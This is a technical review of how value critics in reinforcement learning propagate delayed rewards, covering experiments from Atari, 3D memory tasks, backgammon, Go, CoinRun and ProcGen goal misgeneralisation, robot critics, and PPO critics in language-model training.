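The Atari experiments had a neural critic as the baseline. Arjona-Medina and colleagues trained PPO agents with and without RUDDER on 52 games, for 200 million frames each and with three random seeds. They gave the baseline RUDDER's exploration strategy and kept the relative sizes of rewards, so that a large delayed reward still looked large. They then selected four games in which high scores depend on delayed rewards:

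| Game | Delayed event | Delay in frames | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | strike pins | 200 | 56 | 192 |
| Solaris | navigate map | 122 | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | find treasure | 150 | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | collect divers | 272 | 1,616 | 4,770 |

The delay runs from the first related action to the reward. The agents used only every fourth frame, so the delay lasts about 30 to 70 decisions, fewer than in the key-and-door task.

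RUDDER learned faster in 32 of all 52 games and had the higher final score in 29. If each game were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 29 to 23 would occur about half the time. The evidence for RUDDER therefore comes mainly from the four selected games, where the gains are large.

These gains show that the ordinary critic left much room for improvement, but they don't show why. RUDDER helped in Seaquest, where the screen displays the divers on board, so early and late frames share the relevant feature. It also helped in Bowling, where the early cue is the path of a rolling ball, which looks different in every frame. Without the baseline critic's estimates for individual frames, we cannot tell whether the critic failed to link early frames to the delayed reward in Seaquest or had some other problem.

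### Reading the same fact in every state

Arjona-Medina and colleagues also object to state-based critics on principle. The *Blog post to RUDDER* illustrates the objection with an agent that takes a key and later opens a door. Once the agent has the key, the expected return stays the same until the door is opened, perhaps thousands of steps later. A feed-forward network has no memory, so it must recognise from every image until then that the agent has the key. If it misreads one, its prediction changes even though nothing has happened. An LSTM can store the event once and leave its prediction unchanged until something relevant occurs.

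If a critic misreads one state in 100, it will misread at least one state from step 11 to step 99 in about 59 percent of successful episodes.

The harm from a wrong prediction depends on how the policy uses the critic. If the critic predicts 0 instead of 1 at step 50, the TD error is −1 for the action at step 49 and +1 for the action at step 50. A policy that learns only from these one-step errors is penalised for a harmless action at step 49, by twice the true advantage of taking the key. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the estimated advantage at step 49 is only $-1 + 0.95 = -0.05$. The action at step 50 still has an estimated advantage of +1, but this error comes from the value estimate for the state in which the agent chose that action, so it adds noise without biasing the policy.

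The objection is therefore strongest against a RUDDER-style method that has a feed-forward network and uses the differences as rewards. It appears in the published paper in this setting, as a reason to use an LSTM. The objection is weaker against an ordinary actor-critic with a high $\lambda$.

Shared features also answer part of the objection, because a critic with a key bit applies the same weight to it in all 90 states. With images, the critic has to recognise the key against changing backgrounds, which is harder. A network that has learned to do this near the door may fail in an earlier room, and then the value it learned near the door won't generalise to that room.

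Relying on memory also carries a risk. If the LSTM fails to register the pickup, its prediction may stay wrong for the rest of the episode, whereas a critic that takes the screen as input may correct its prediction at the next step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that the LSTM's errors largely cancel when RUDDER takes differences between successive predictions, because those predictions rely on the same memory. This is plausible for a constant error, but taking differences doesn't help if the network missed the event that should have changed the prediction. In their preprint, they also acknowledge that LSTMs have problems with very long sequences and that redistribution can introduce spurious rewards.

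### A key, a distractor and a door

In some tasks, the current observation doesn't show the relevant fact. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues studied such tasks in simulated 3D rooms in *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value* (2019). In each task, the agent first does something useful without reward, then collects apples for points, and finally can earn a distal reward that depends on what it did at the start.

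In Passive Visual Match, the agent sees a coloured square at the start and must later choose the matching one. An agent with an external memory took roughly the same number of episodes to learn this whether the distractor phase in between lasted 0, 15, 30, 45 or 60 seconds. But the agent sees the square without having to act, so the task tests memory more than credit for early actions.

In Active Visual Match, the agent must first search for the square. The distractor phase lasts 30 seconds, or 450 steps. When the apples were worth nothing, memory agents with a discount factor close to 1 solved the task. With apples worth one point each, an agent with $\gamma = 0.998$ still learned, but more slowly. At five points each, the variance of the apple rewards was 630, and none of the ordinary agents learned to search.

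The results for Key-to-Door were similar. The agent has to pick up a key in the first phase to open a door in the last. When the apple rewards varied little, even an LSTM agent with $\gamma = 1$ and no external memory solved the task. As the variance increased, it performed worse.

Hung and colleagues explain this with a signal-to-noise ratio for the policy gradient in the first phase. At $\gamma = 1$ it is approximately

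$$\frac{\lVert \mathrm{E}[\Delta\theta] \rVert^2}{C\,\mathrm{Var}\big[\sum_{\text{apples}} r\big] + \mathrm{Var}[\Delta\theta \mid \text{no distractor}]}$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the estimated policy update and $C$ does not depend on the rewards. The length of the distractor phase doesn't appear directly. It matters if a longer phase brings more variable rewards, or if the agent discounts. Over 450 steps, a reward keeps 41 percent of its value at $\gamma = 0.998$ but only about $10^{-8}$ at $\gamma = 0.96$.

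Generalising from late states to early ones would let the critic avoid the apple noise. No apples remain when the agent reaches the door, so an update there depends only on the distal reward. If that update also raised the critic's estimate just after the pickup, taking the key would produce a positive TD error regardless of how many apples followed. The baseline agents bootstrapped from the next step, so their policies could have used this signal. Their failure with noisy apples suggests that their critics generalised too weakly or not at all.

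The start and end of the task also have little in common on the screen. The start shows a key and the end shows a door, so a critic that doesn't remember the pickup has no obvious shared feature to use. The failure is therefore evidence that recurrent critics don't automatically link early and late states across the delay, but it doesn't show what they would do if a shared feature stayed in view.

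### What memory adds

Temporal Value Transport (TVT), the method Hung and colleagues propose, uses memory to connect the two ends. Their agent stores a summary of each step and searches these summaries when it needs to predict a value or choose an action. If it strongly recalls an earlier step $t_1$ at a later step $t_3$, TVT adds part of the later value to the training target for the earlier step:

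$$\tilde R_{t_1} = r_{t_1} + \gamma V_{t_1+1} + \alpha V_{t_3}$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets how much value TVT carries back to earlier steps. The agent divides this value among those steps according to how much attention it paid to each, excluding very recent ones.

TVT solved both Active Visual Match and Key-to-Door with noisy apples. The agent should go to the door whether or not it has the key, so choosing what to do there requires no memory. But predicting the value at the door does require memory, and this was enough for the agent to recall picking up the key and send value back to that moment. The variance of the training target in the first phase was almost 100 times smaller than that of the undiscounted return.

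Hung and colleagues also tested whether a memory had to look like what the agent saw when it recalled it. TVT learned just as easily with a blue key as with a black one. Unlike bridging through visible features, attention can thus connect two moments that look different, if recalling one helps to predict the value at the other.

Memory can also create the similarity that bridging needs. A unit in a recurrent critic works like the key bit if it switches on when the agent takes the key and stays on until the end of the episode. It is hard for the critic to learn to switch this unit on before it has evidence that the key matters. In Passive Visual Match, the successful agent also learned to reconstruct its observations from its stored summaries. An agent with the same kind of memory but no reconstruction did worse, and one with only an LSTM scored no better than chance.

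The value estimates of trained agents in Active Visual Match show how TVT differs from an ordinary critic. With $\gamma = 0.96$, the ordinary memory agent's estimates closely matched the discounted return, so value from the last phase had not spread to the first. TVT's first-phase estimates were higher than the discounted return because they included transported value. These higher estimates would be errors in an ordinary critic at that discount factor, but TVT is designed to produce them.

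TVT performed slightly worse than the same agent without it on one task that needed memory but not long-term credit assignment. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where the agent must find a long sequence of actions before it sees any reward, TVT never triggered.

### Varying delay and noise separately

Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, separated the effect of the delay from that of noisy rewards. Their method, R-HCA, learns a hindsight model $h_k(a \mid s,r)$, which estimates how likely it is that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given the reward $r$ that arrived $k$ steps later. With an exact model, the action value is

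$$q^{\pi}(s_t,a) = \mathrm{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\,\frac{h_k(a \mid s_t,R_{t+k})}{\pi(a \mid s_t)}\,R_{t+k}\Big]$$

where $R_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps after the action. In the key-and-door task, a reward of 1 means that the agent certainly took the key. The ratio for taking it is therefore $1/0.5 = 2$, and since half of all episodes succeed, the average is 1, the correct value. A reward from an apple says nothing about the key. Its ratio is 1 for both actions, so it adds the same amount to each and doesn't affect the choice.

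One of their tasks, Umbrella, has ideal features for bridging. An episode lasts 50 steps, and only the first action matters. From then on, the state includes two bits that record that action and two that record the context. The final reward is +0.02 if the action matches the context and −0.02 if it doesn't. At every earlier step, the agent receives −0.08 or +0.12 at random.

The sum of the random rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so it takes about 2,450 episodes of each kind for the observed returns to separate a right first action from a wrong one by two standard errors. The final reward has no noise. If a critic propagated it perfectly to the early states, the one-step TD error would include only one random reward, and about 50 episodes of each kind would be enough.

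Ramesh and colleagues trained actor-critics with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.8 and 1. All learned more slowly than R-HCA and COCOA, an earlier hindsight method that handles immediate rewards less efficiently. Shared features and a noiseless late reward were evidently not enough for the critic to generalise quickly from late states to early ones. One likely reason is that the true value falls from about 1 to 0 as the random rewards run out, while the match raises or lowers it by only 0.02. The match accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in value, so learning its effect barely reduces the squared error the critic is trained on. The critic also has to combine the action with the context, because neither predicts the final reward by itself.

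In the other task, Planned Catch, Ramesh and colleagues could vary delay and noise independently. A piece of fruit falls through a grid 40 rows high and five columns wide, and the agent moves a paddle to catch it. The paddle locks in place after the first $L$ steps. The agent receives a random reward of $+\kappa$ or $-\kappa$ at each step before the last, then 1 for a catch or −1 for a miss. With $L = 4$, the outcome comes about 35 steps after the last useful action, while with $L = 40$ the agent can move until the end.

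At $\kappa = 1.5$, the actor-critic with $\lambda = 0.8$ failed almost entirely when the paddle locked early, and it matched R-HCA only when the paddle locked late in the episode. At $\kappa = 0.5$, the actor-critic was the best method for nearly all values of $L$. R-HCA performed about equally well in all conditions, including the easier ones. The actor-critic also learned much faster than the hindsight methods in Lunar Lander, a landing task with frequent rewards, and slightly faster in CartPole, a balancing task.

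The low-noise result is the best evidence here that an ordinary critic can learn across a delay of this length. The critic was a feed-forward network with no memory, so it had to read the same fact from its input repeatedly, but it still learned. Observed returns can't explain its success with an early lock-in, because at $\lambda = 0.8$ a reward 35 steps away has a weight of only 0.0004 in the target. Most of the information must have come through bootstrapping or shared features.

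Once the paddle locks, the paddle and the falling fruit stay in their columns until the end, and the outcome depends on whether those columns match. A person would see at once that the states along the way are alike. But if each cell of the grid is a separate input, the fruit activates a different input in every row, and the critic has to learn that these rows are equivalent before it can generalise from one to another.

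### Transformer critics

*Chunking the Critic* (Tian, Celik and Neumann, 2026) trains a Transformer, a neural network that uses attention to relate the elements of a sequence, as a critic for simulated robot control. Its sequence consists of the current state and the actions that follow it. The critic has no access to earlier states, so it lacks the kind of memory that TVT uses and would have no record of a key that the agent picked up 90 steps ago.

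The critic predicts the return after taking a sequence of actions, with a separate prediction for each length from 1 to as many as 16. The target for each length adds up the rewards over that many steps and then bootstraps. Tian and colleagues keep the predictions separate because averaging the targets would dilute sparse rewards. For example, if the only reward comes on the 16th step, only one of the 16 targets includes it.

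In a task where a robot must push a box into position, the method succeeded 96.8 percent of the time when the reward measured progress along the way. When the same position and orientation terms counted only at the last step, it succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for an earlier Transformer-based method that plans whole trajectories. The state has the same features in both versions, so the drop is a fairly direct measure of how much delaying the reward lowers this agent's success rate. It doesn't measure how well the critic generalises from late states to early ones, because a late state with the box in place is a poor guide to an early one where the robot has yet to move it.

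Tian and colleagues also found that the Transformer outperformed feed-forward and recurrent critics in box pushing, but they made these comparisons with frequent rewards. Whether its advantage grows or shrinks with delayed reward is still unknown.

### The missing experiment

These experiments varied the delay and the noise far more often than the similarity between early and late states:

| Task | Delay | Reward noise | Similarity of early and late states |
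|---|---|---|---|
| Grid World, Trace-Back | varied | not varied separately | not varied |
| The Choice | varied | grows with the delay | not varied |
| Active Visual Match | 30 seconds, or 60 for TVT | varied | not varied |
| Key-to-Door | fixed | varied | key colour, for TVT |
| Umbrella | fixed | fixed | not varied |
| Planned Catch | varied | varied | not varied |
| Box pushing | frequent or final reward | fixed | not varied |

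The blue key comes closest, but it tested what a memory search can find and not how an ordinary critic generalises.

A better test could start from the key-and-door task with its delay of 90 steps and add a row of ten symbols on the screen to show that the agent has the key. Halfway to the door, $c$ of the symbols stay the same and the others change into symbols that never appear earlier. The row still shows at every step that the agent has the key, so changing $c$ alters the similarity between early and late states while the information and the true values stay the same.

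The overlap rule predicts the result for a linear critic with one feature per symbol and one for the door. If the critic fits the reward at the door exactly after the first successful episode, its estimate at step 11 rises to $c/11$, where $c$ is the number of symbols that stay the same. The estimate is 0.91 if all ten stay the same, 0.45 if five do and 0 if none do. Unrewarded visits to the door then move it towards $c/10$.

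The experimenter would train a neural critic only on the last ten steps of each episode, then measure the jump in value between steps 10 and 11. A table trained on the same data should show no jump for any $c$.

The next stage would train complete agents on all steps, with delays of 10, 90 and 900, and count the episodes until they reliably take the key. If the critic relies mainly on bridging, learning time should depend strongly on $c$ and only weakly on the delay. If it relies mainly on bootstrapping, the delay should matter more. Adding apples would test whether a bridge protects the agent from noisy rewards. Letting only 2 in 10 agents reach the door would test whether greater similarity then makes the critic's estimates worse. In a final version, the symbols would appear only when the agent picks up the key, so that only a critic with memory could connect the key to the door.

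## What inspection of critics in games and robots has shown

Several research groups have examined trained critics to find out which features of a board or screen raise or lower their estimates. This can show whether a critic relies on a feature that early and late states share, and whether that feature leads to reward. It can't show whether an early estimate came from bridging, bootstrapping or observed returns, so it can't show that bridging made learning faster.

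### What a backgammon network learned first

In backgammon, two players roll dice and move their checkers in opposite directions along a track. The first to take all their checkers off the board wins. Landing on a single opposing checker, called a blot, sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers on the same point block the opponent. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro (1992) trained a neural network to predict the winner from the position. The network played both sides, always choosing the move with the best predicted outcome, and the only reward was the result of the game.

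Backgammon games between people last about 50 to 60 steps. Tesauro set $\lambda$ to 0.7, so the result of a game has a weight of only $2 \times 10^{-8}$ in the training of a position 50 steps earlier. Nearly everything the network learned about openings must therefore have come through bootstrapping or shared weights. The best network trained this way, whose input was little more than the number of checkers at each location, won 66.2 percent of its games against a typical commercial program, compared with 59.4 percent for the best network trained on a human expert's choice of moves.

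Tesauro (1995) reports in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that TD-Gammon's network learned in its first few thousand games to hit blots, to avoid leaving its own and to build new points. A weighted sum of the inputs can express all of this, so Tesauro concludes that the network learns the linear part of the value function first. This part already plays better than a typical human beginner. It gives each point the same value in every position, much as the two-feature critic gives the key the same value at steps 11 and 100. What the network learns about a point near the end of a game therefore also changes its estimates for openings.

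Tesauro gives the 7 point, just outside a player's home quadrant, as an example of a point that needs more than one value. It is an asset early in the game, because it blocks the opponent and gives the player's own checkers somewhere to land, but a liability once all the other checkers are home. A single weight can't be both positive and negative, so a network that learned the weight mainly from late positions would avoid a good point in the opening. Tesauro's network learned only later in training that the value of the 7 point depends on the other checkers.

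### Good openings and poor endgames

Tesauro found that the network played well early in the game, while the two sides could still hit and block each other, and rather poorly in the final race. If accurate judgement had started in the last positions and spread to earlier ones, the network should have played best near the end. In 248 racing positions, it chose the expert's move about 65 percent of the time, substantially less often than networks trained only on races. Later versions of TD-Gammon played almost as well as the best humans but still made small technical errors in the endgame.

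Tesauro infers that how a network represents positions matters more than how far they are from the end. Networks trained only on the last phase, in which both players take their checkers off, illustrate this. The lead in the race, measured by the total distance the checkers have to travel, is a feature of both early and late positions in this phase, but it predicts the winner well only while many checkers remain. TD learning works best when the later of two estimates is more accurate, but in this phase the prediction error generally grew towards the end.

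The weights of the full-game network show that one hidden unit responds to Black's lead in the race. This feature is present from the first move to the last, so the network could use it to generalise from late positions to early ones. Another unit responds to the conditions for a Black attack, such as White blots and White checkers waiting to re-enter the board. An attack is usually over well before the game ends, so the final positions provide little evidence of its value. The network has to learn that value from positions in between, as with the key that the agent uses up at a gate.

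The network also chose moves better than one would expect from the errors in its estimates. Its estimates of the chance of winning were usually off by about 10 percent, while the best move was often better than the alternatives by 1 percent or less. Tesauro explains that the positions after each possible move are similar, so the network makes nearly the same error on all of them and the errors cancel when it compares moves. If the true chances after two moves are 84.6 and 84.0 percent, estimates of 71.9 and 62.1 are far off but select the right move, while estimates of 84.2 and 84.3 are close but select the wrong one. But an error in the value of a feature doesn't cancel if only one of the moves creates that feature. For example, a wrong value for the 7 point affects the choice between a move that occupies it and one that doesn't.

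Training times hint at the effect of delay. The networks for the last phase, where games last about 14 steps, needed tens of thousands of training games, as did those for races of about 20 steps. The networks for the full game needed 50,000 to 200,000, depending on their size. Tesauro suggests that training time may depend more on the number of weights than on the length of the game. This fits a critic that generalises widely, but the three tasks also differed in their inputs and difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of delay.

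### A Go network that memorised games

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo (2016) had a value network that learned to predict the winner from a board position. Every position in a game had the same target, the final result. When the developers trained the network on complete games between human players, it memorised the results of individual games, and its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones.

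Stones in Go stay in place unless captured, so a late position contains most of the stones from earlier positions in the same game. This gives the positions the large overlap that bridging requires. But the arrangement of stones also identifies the game, so an update on a late position can raise the network's estimates for earlier positions in that game without improving its estimates for other games.

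The developers then had the program play against itself and took 30 million positions, each from a different game. The error was now 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on positions the network hadn't seen. The source of the games had changed as well as the sampling, so the change in error may not be due to sampling alone. But with only one position per game, the network could no longer predict a position's result by remembering the result of another position in the same game. Anything it learned from late positions and applied to an early one had to come from other games.

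### Objects that change the estimate in CoinRun

In the video game CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps through a level, avoids enemies and buzzsaws, and receives its only reward for reaching the coin at the end. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained a PPO agent on randomly generated levels for about 2 billion steps. With a discount factor of 0.999, the value of a state is close to the probability of completing the level.

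"Understanding RL Vision" studied a critic trained on the video game CoinRun. It used attribution, which estimates how much each part of a hidden layer contributes to the network's output, on a layer that had learned to detect objects. Coins raised the critic's estimate, while obstacles and enemies lowered it. A buzzsaw looks the same near the start of a level as near the end, so the critic could have learned its value in one place and applied it in the other. But hitting a buzzsaw ends the attempt at once, so the critic could equally have learned the danger from observed returns wherever buzzsaws appeared.

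Hilton and colleagues also found two cases in which the critic detected an object that wasn't there. In one, its estimate rose from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, resembled a coin. In the other, its estimate fell from 94 to 85 percent because the crouching agent, against a mottled background, resembled a buzzsaw. Neither error affected the agent's behaviour. With the agent's $\lambda$ of 0.95, errors this short would also do little harm in training.

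Attribution can be misleading, so Hilton and colleagues checked it by editing the network's weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. Over 10,000 levels, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent of levels, while failures caused by enemies hardly changed. When the researchers instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, buzzsaws caused failures in 32.2 percent of levels, so the edited network must have had some other way to detect them. The test confirms that the agent uses the feature, but it measures only the policy's behaviour, and the evidence about the critic's estimates still comes from attribution.

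The results depended on training with many different levels. Hilton and colleagues trained two agents on each of several fixed sets of levels, and two researchers judged how many of each agent's features made sense:

| Training levels | Completed, training levels | Completed, new levels | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.97% | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97% | 68% |
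| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99% | 84% |

Each figure is an average. The judgements were subjective, and for one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5 percent of the features interpretable and the other only 8.75 percent. But the small and large sets differ clearly. With 100 levels, the critic's estimate rose smoothly through a level and relied on irrelevant background objects. Hilton and colleagues think the critic had memorised how many steps were left.

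### Levels that look alike but differ in length

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same behaviour in Ninja, one of the ProcGen games. The agent receives a reward of 10 at the goal and nothing before it. They compared two levels that open with the same arrangement of objects on different backgrounds. The best action is the same in both, but a standard PPO agent takes 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. At a discount factor of 0.999, for example, the opening states would be worth about 9.8 and 9.5.

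Given two levels of different length, the critic of an agent trained on 200 levels correctly gave the shorter one the higher estimate. The arrangement of objects doesn't indicate a level's length, so the critic must have relied on something specific to the level, such as the background. During a level, the critic's estimate rose almost in a straight line, like the true value. An agent trained on 10,000 levels did better on new levels, but its critic's estimates were less accurate and didn't follow this line.

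A critic can generalise from late states to early ones through a background feature that predicts reward on only one level. If a level's early and late screens have similar black backgrounds, a reward at the end raises the critic's estimate at the start, and on that level the higher estimate is right. On a new level, the colour doesn't predict reward. Accurate early estimates on training levels are therefore weak evidence that a critic has found a feature that leads to reward. Designers also can't give the critic the remaining time, as they can with a fixed time limit, because the length of a new level isn't known in advance.

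Memorising levels can also harm the policy, because many agents use one network for both the policy and the critic. The policy can then use the features that help the critic recognise a level. Raileanu and Fergus used separate networks. Earlier work had found that separation alone makes the policy learn much more slowly, since its network no longer gets the frequent training signal from the value targets. They therefore trained the policy network to predict advantages as well, because advantages depend much less than values on how many steps remain.

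On a scale where PPO scores 100, their agent scored 131 on training levels and 162 on new ones. The best earlier method scored 144.5 on training levels and 152 on new ones. When the policy network predicted values instead of advantages, performance on new levels fell, even though a separate network still served as the critic. This supports the idea that learning to predict values harms the policy's features. But performance also fell on training levels, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation.

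Raileanu and Fergus also report that PPO agents trained on more levels had larger value errors and did better on new levels. This is weaker evidence, because the number of levels could cause both. Their new agent's critic still produced the nearly straight line, which suggests that the critic still memorised lengths but no longer influenced the policy's features.

A further variant trained the policy's features so that another network couldn't use them to predict which of two screens came first. This is almost the reverse of the remedy that Penedones and colleagues tested in mazes, where a classifier learned to predict how many steps separate two states. A critic has to estimate how far away the reward is, while a policy often only has to choose the next action, so the two methods don't conflict. The variant scored 163.7, compared with 162.3 without the extra training, a difference well within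 the variation between runs.

### When the coin is somewhere else

In standard CoinRun the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so an agent can earn full reward by pursuing the coin, the wall or the right-hand side. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained PPO agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue the wrong goal.

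In a separate test of the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin, its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Like the lamp in the earlier example, the end of the level had gained value because it accompanied the reward.

The critic is right to assign little value to a coin in the middle of a level if the current policy runs past it. Its high estimate at the end of a level without a coin is a clearer mistake, because the agent has nothing to collect there.

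This result seems to conflict with the attribution study, in which coins raised the estimate. But the coin was always at the end of that study's levels too, so attribution couldn't show how the critic would value a coin elsewhere. The background shape that resembled a coin was also next to a wall, so the network may have learned to detect a coin-like shape beside a wall, although one case isn't enough to establish this.

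Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the end wall. It continued to the right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. A policy that followed the critic's estimate would have stayed there or come back. After training, the policy chooses actions without using the critic, and those actions need not lead to states with high estimates. The agent's behaviour therefore can't show which features raise a critic's estimate.

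Judged by the agents' behaviour, more varied training reduced the problem. Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the original failure and reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level learned to collect them anywhere. In a maze game, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained with cheese near the upper right corner kept heading for that corner until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

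A simple calculation for a linear critic shows why a few exceptions can be enough to separate the coin from the wall. Suppose the critic has one feature for each and trains on the last state of every successful episode. If the two always appear together, they share the credit equally, like the key and the lamp. If 2 percent of those states have the coin without the wall, the only exact fit gives the coin a weight of 1 and the wall a weight of 0. With a step size of 0.1, the remaining error halves about every 700 episodes, which is slow for a small example but a negligible part of training runs this long.

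### Surplus keys

Another of Langosco and colleagues' games, Keys and Chests, closely resembles the key-and-door task. The agent collects keys in a maze, and each chest it opens gives a reward and uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory at the top of the screen.

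A critic that generalised from the training mazes could have caused this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version in which most mazes have either 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests. With 3 keys and 10 chests, rewarding keys as well as chests barely changes the best behaviour, because nearly every key will open a chest. Ignoring discounting, suppose a critic learns from these mazes that each key in the inventory adds 1 to the return. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, it predicts a return of 10 for an agent holding all the keys, but the agent can earn at most 3.

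Langosco and colleagues offer a related explanation, that collecting keys is an easier goal to learn because it happens more often than opening chests. But in this game they measured only the agents' behaviour. The policy and the critic had learned different things in CoinRun, so the detours for keys don't establish that the critic overvalued keys. A direct test would compare the critic's estimates for the same maze with no chests left and different numbers of keys in the inventory.

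### Critics that watch robots

Critics for real robots can learn from camera images how close a task is to completion. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained its model $\pi^*_{0.6}$ (November 2025) with a critic that predicts how many steps remain until the robot succeeds. The targets come from complete recorded episodes, including failures, which carry a large penalty. Early states therefore have their own targets, so the critic's estimates for them can be accurate without generalising from late states.

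A steady rise in such a critic's estimate during a successful attempt is hard to interpret, because the critic may be responding to the state of the objects, such as a half-folded shirt, or to incidental features of a familiar recording, as the CoinRun critic did after training on 100 levels. Attempts with setbacks are more informative, because a critic that tracks the folding should lower its estimate if the robot drops the shirt and has to start again. Repeating the test with unfamiliar shirts and rooms would show whether the critic depends on details of the training recordings.

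Even a critic that passes these tests may have little opportunity to generalise from late states to early ones. A crumpled shirt at the start looks quite unlike a folded one at the end, and the misplaced box in the box-pushing task presents the same difficulty. The critic may therefore have to learn the value of each stage from the one that follows or from complete episodes.

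## Critics in language-model training

When a language model writes an answer, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), so each state contains all the earlier ones. Much current training uses no discounting and gives a reward only at the end, for example 1 if a program finds the final answer correct and 0 if not. With this 0-or-1 reward, the value of an unfinished text is the probability that the model will go on to succeed. The critic is usually a second language model that outputs an estimate of this value after every token instead of predicting the next token.

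Adding a given token to a text always leads to the same next state, so the token's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. A perfect critic would show which step of a long calculation went wrong. But an answer can have 8,000 tokens, almost 90 times the delay in the key-and-door task. A long passage also almost never recurs word for word, so the critic must base its estimates on other texts, either their endings or their beginnings.

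### A critic that has seen only finished answers

Developers who train language models on human feedback first train a reward model, which scores finished answers roughly as people would. Because the reward model, like a critic, reads text and outputs a number, developers often use a copy of it as the starting point for the critic. The reward model is trained only on its score at the last token of each answer, so everything the critic has learned about reward at the start comes from final states, as with the two-feature critic that updates only at the door. Its first scores for unfinished text therefore directly test whether what it learned from final states generalises to earlier ones.

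Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that the critic generalises badly to early tokens in a long chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. The earlier the token, the lower the critic's score tended to be. They attribute this to the reward model, which gives text low scores for being unfinished. The correct value depends on how the model will complete the text, so text should not score low just because it is unfinished.

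A four-token answer shows what this does to the policy. Suppose the final reward is 0.8 and every token is an ordinary choice, so the true value is 0.8 throughout and all true advantages are 0. The critic's scores rise from 0.2 to 0.8 as the text becomes more complete:

| Token | Critic's value before the token | TD error | Advantage at λ = 0.95 | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0 |
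| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first token gets the most credit because most of the rise is still ahead of it. This would happen whatever the token was.

The measurements show that the average of the early scores is wrong, but not whether the critic can tell a promising beginning from a poor one. Part of the error may also come from scale, since a reward model's scores may have a different range from the rewards in the new task, which were 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. When Yuan and colleagues later trained the critic on unfinished text, its error fell quickly at first and then slowly. They interpret the quick phase as the critic adjusting its range and the slow phase as it learning which tokens are better.

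### Why answers became shorter

When Yuan and colleagues trained a model with ordinary PPO, its answers became much shorter soon after training began, and its scores on a mathematics test fell. The reward can't have caused this, because it was based only on whether the final result was correct. Yuan and colleagues blame the inflated advantages of early tokens, but say little about how these lead a model to stop sooner.

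A longer version of the example suggests one way. Suppose the critic's scores rise evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 over 1,000 tokens. Each token raises the score by 0.0006, and at $\lambda = 0.95$ the advantage adds up about 20 such steps, so a token in the middle gets about 0.012. The critic predicts 0.5 there, so if answers that stop at that point earn 0.6 on average, stopping gets an advantage of 0.1. The policy learns to stop, even though continuing would have earned 0.8. At $\lambda = 1$, continuing would get an advantage of 0.3, and the error would not harm this choice.

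### Rewards that fade on the way back

Even a critic that starts with perfect estimates has a different problem, because PPO commonly uses $\lambda = 0.95$ for the critic's targets as well as for the policy's advantages. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *VAPO* that a reward 100 tokens away then has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. At 1,000 tokens the weight is about $5 \times 10^{-23}$.

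Bootstrapping at this setting moves information about 20 tokens at a time, so information from the end of an 8,000-token answer needs about 400 jumps to reach the beginning, unless shared features carry it there sooner. Meanwhile, the true values change as the policy improves. The low scores inherited from the reward model make the critic's starting values wrong, and the fading reward slows the correction of any error.

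### Two remedies

Yuan and colleagues address the critic's initialisation by pretraining it. They generate answers with a fixed policy and train the critic on Monte Carlo targets, so the target for every token is the final reward. To stop the reward from fading in later training, they set $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic's targets and 0.95 for the policy's advantages. The critic's targets then involve no bootstrapping, and the smaller $\lambda$ still reduces the variance of the policy's advantages.

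Their method is called VC-PPO, and VAPO adds five further changes to it. Both groups, which overlap and work at ByteDance, trained the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and tested it on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for school students. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

| Training method | VC-PPO experiments | VAPO experiments |
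|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Full method without value pretraining | – | 11 |
| Full method without separate λs | 29.4 | 33 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| Critic-free method | 35.8 (GRPO) | 50 (DAPO) |

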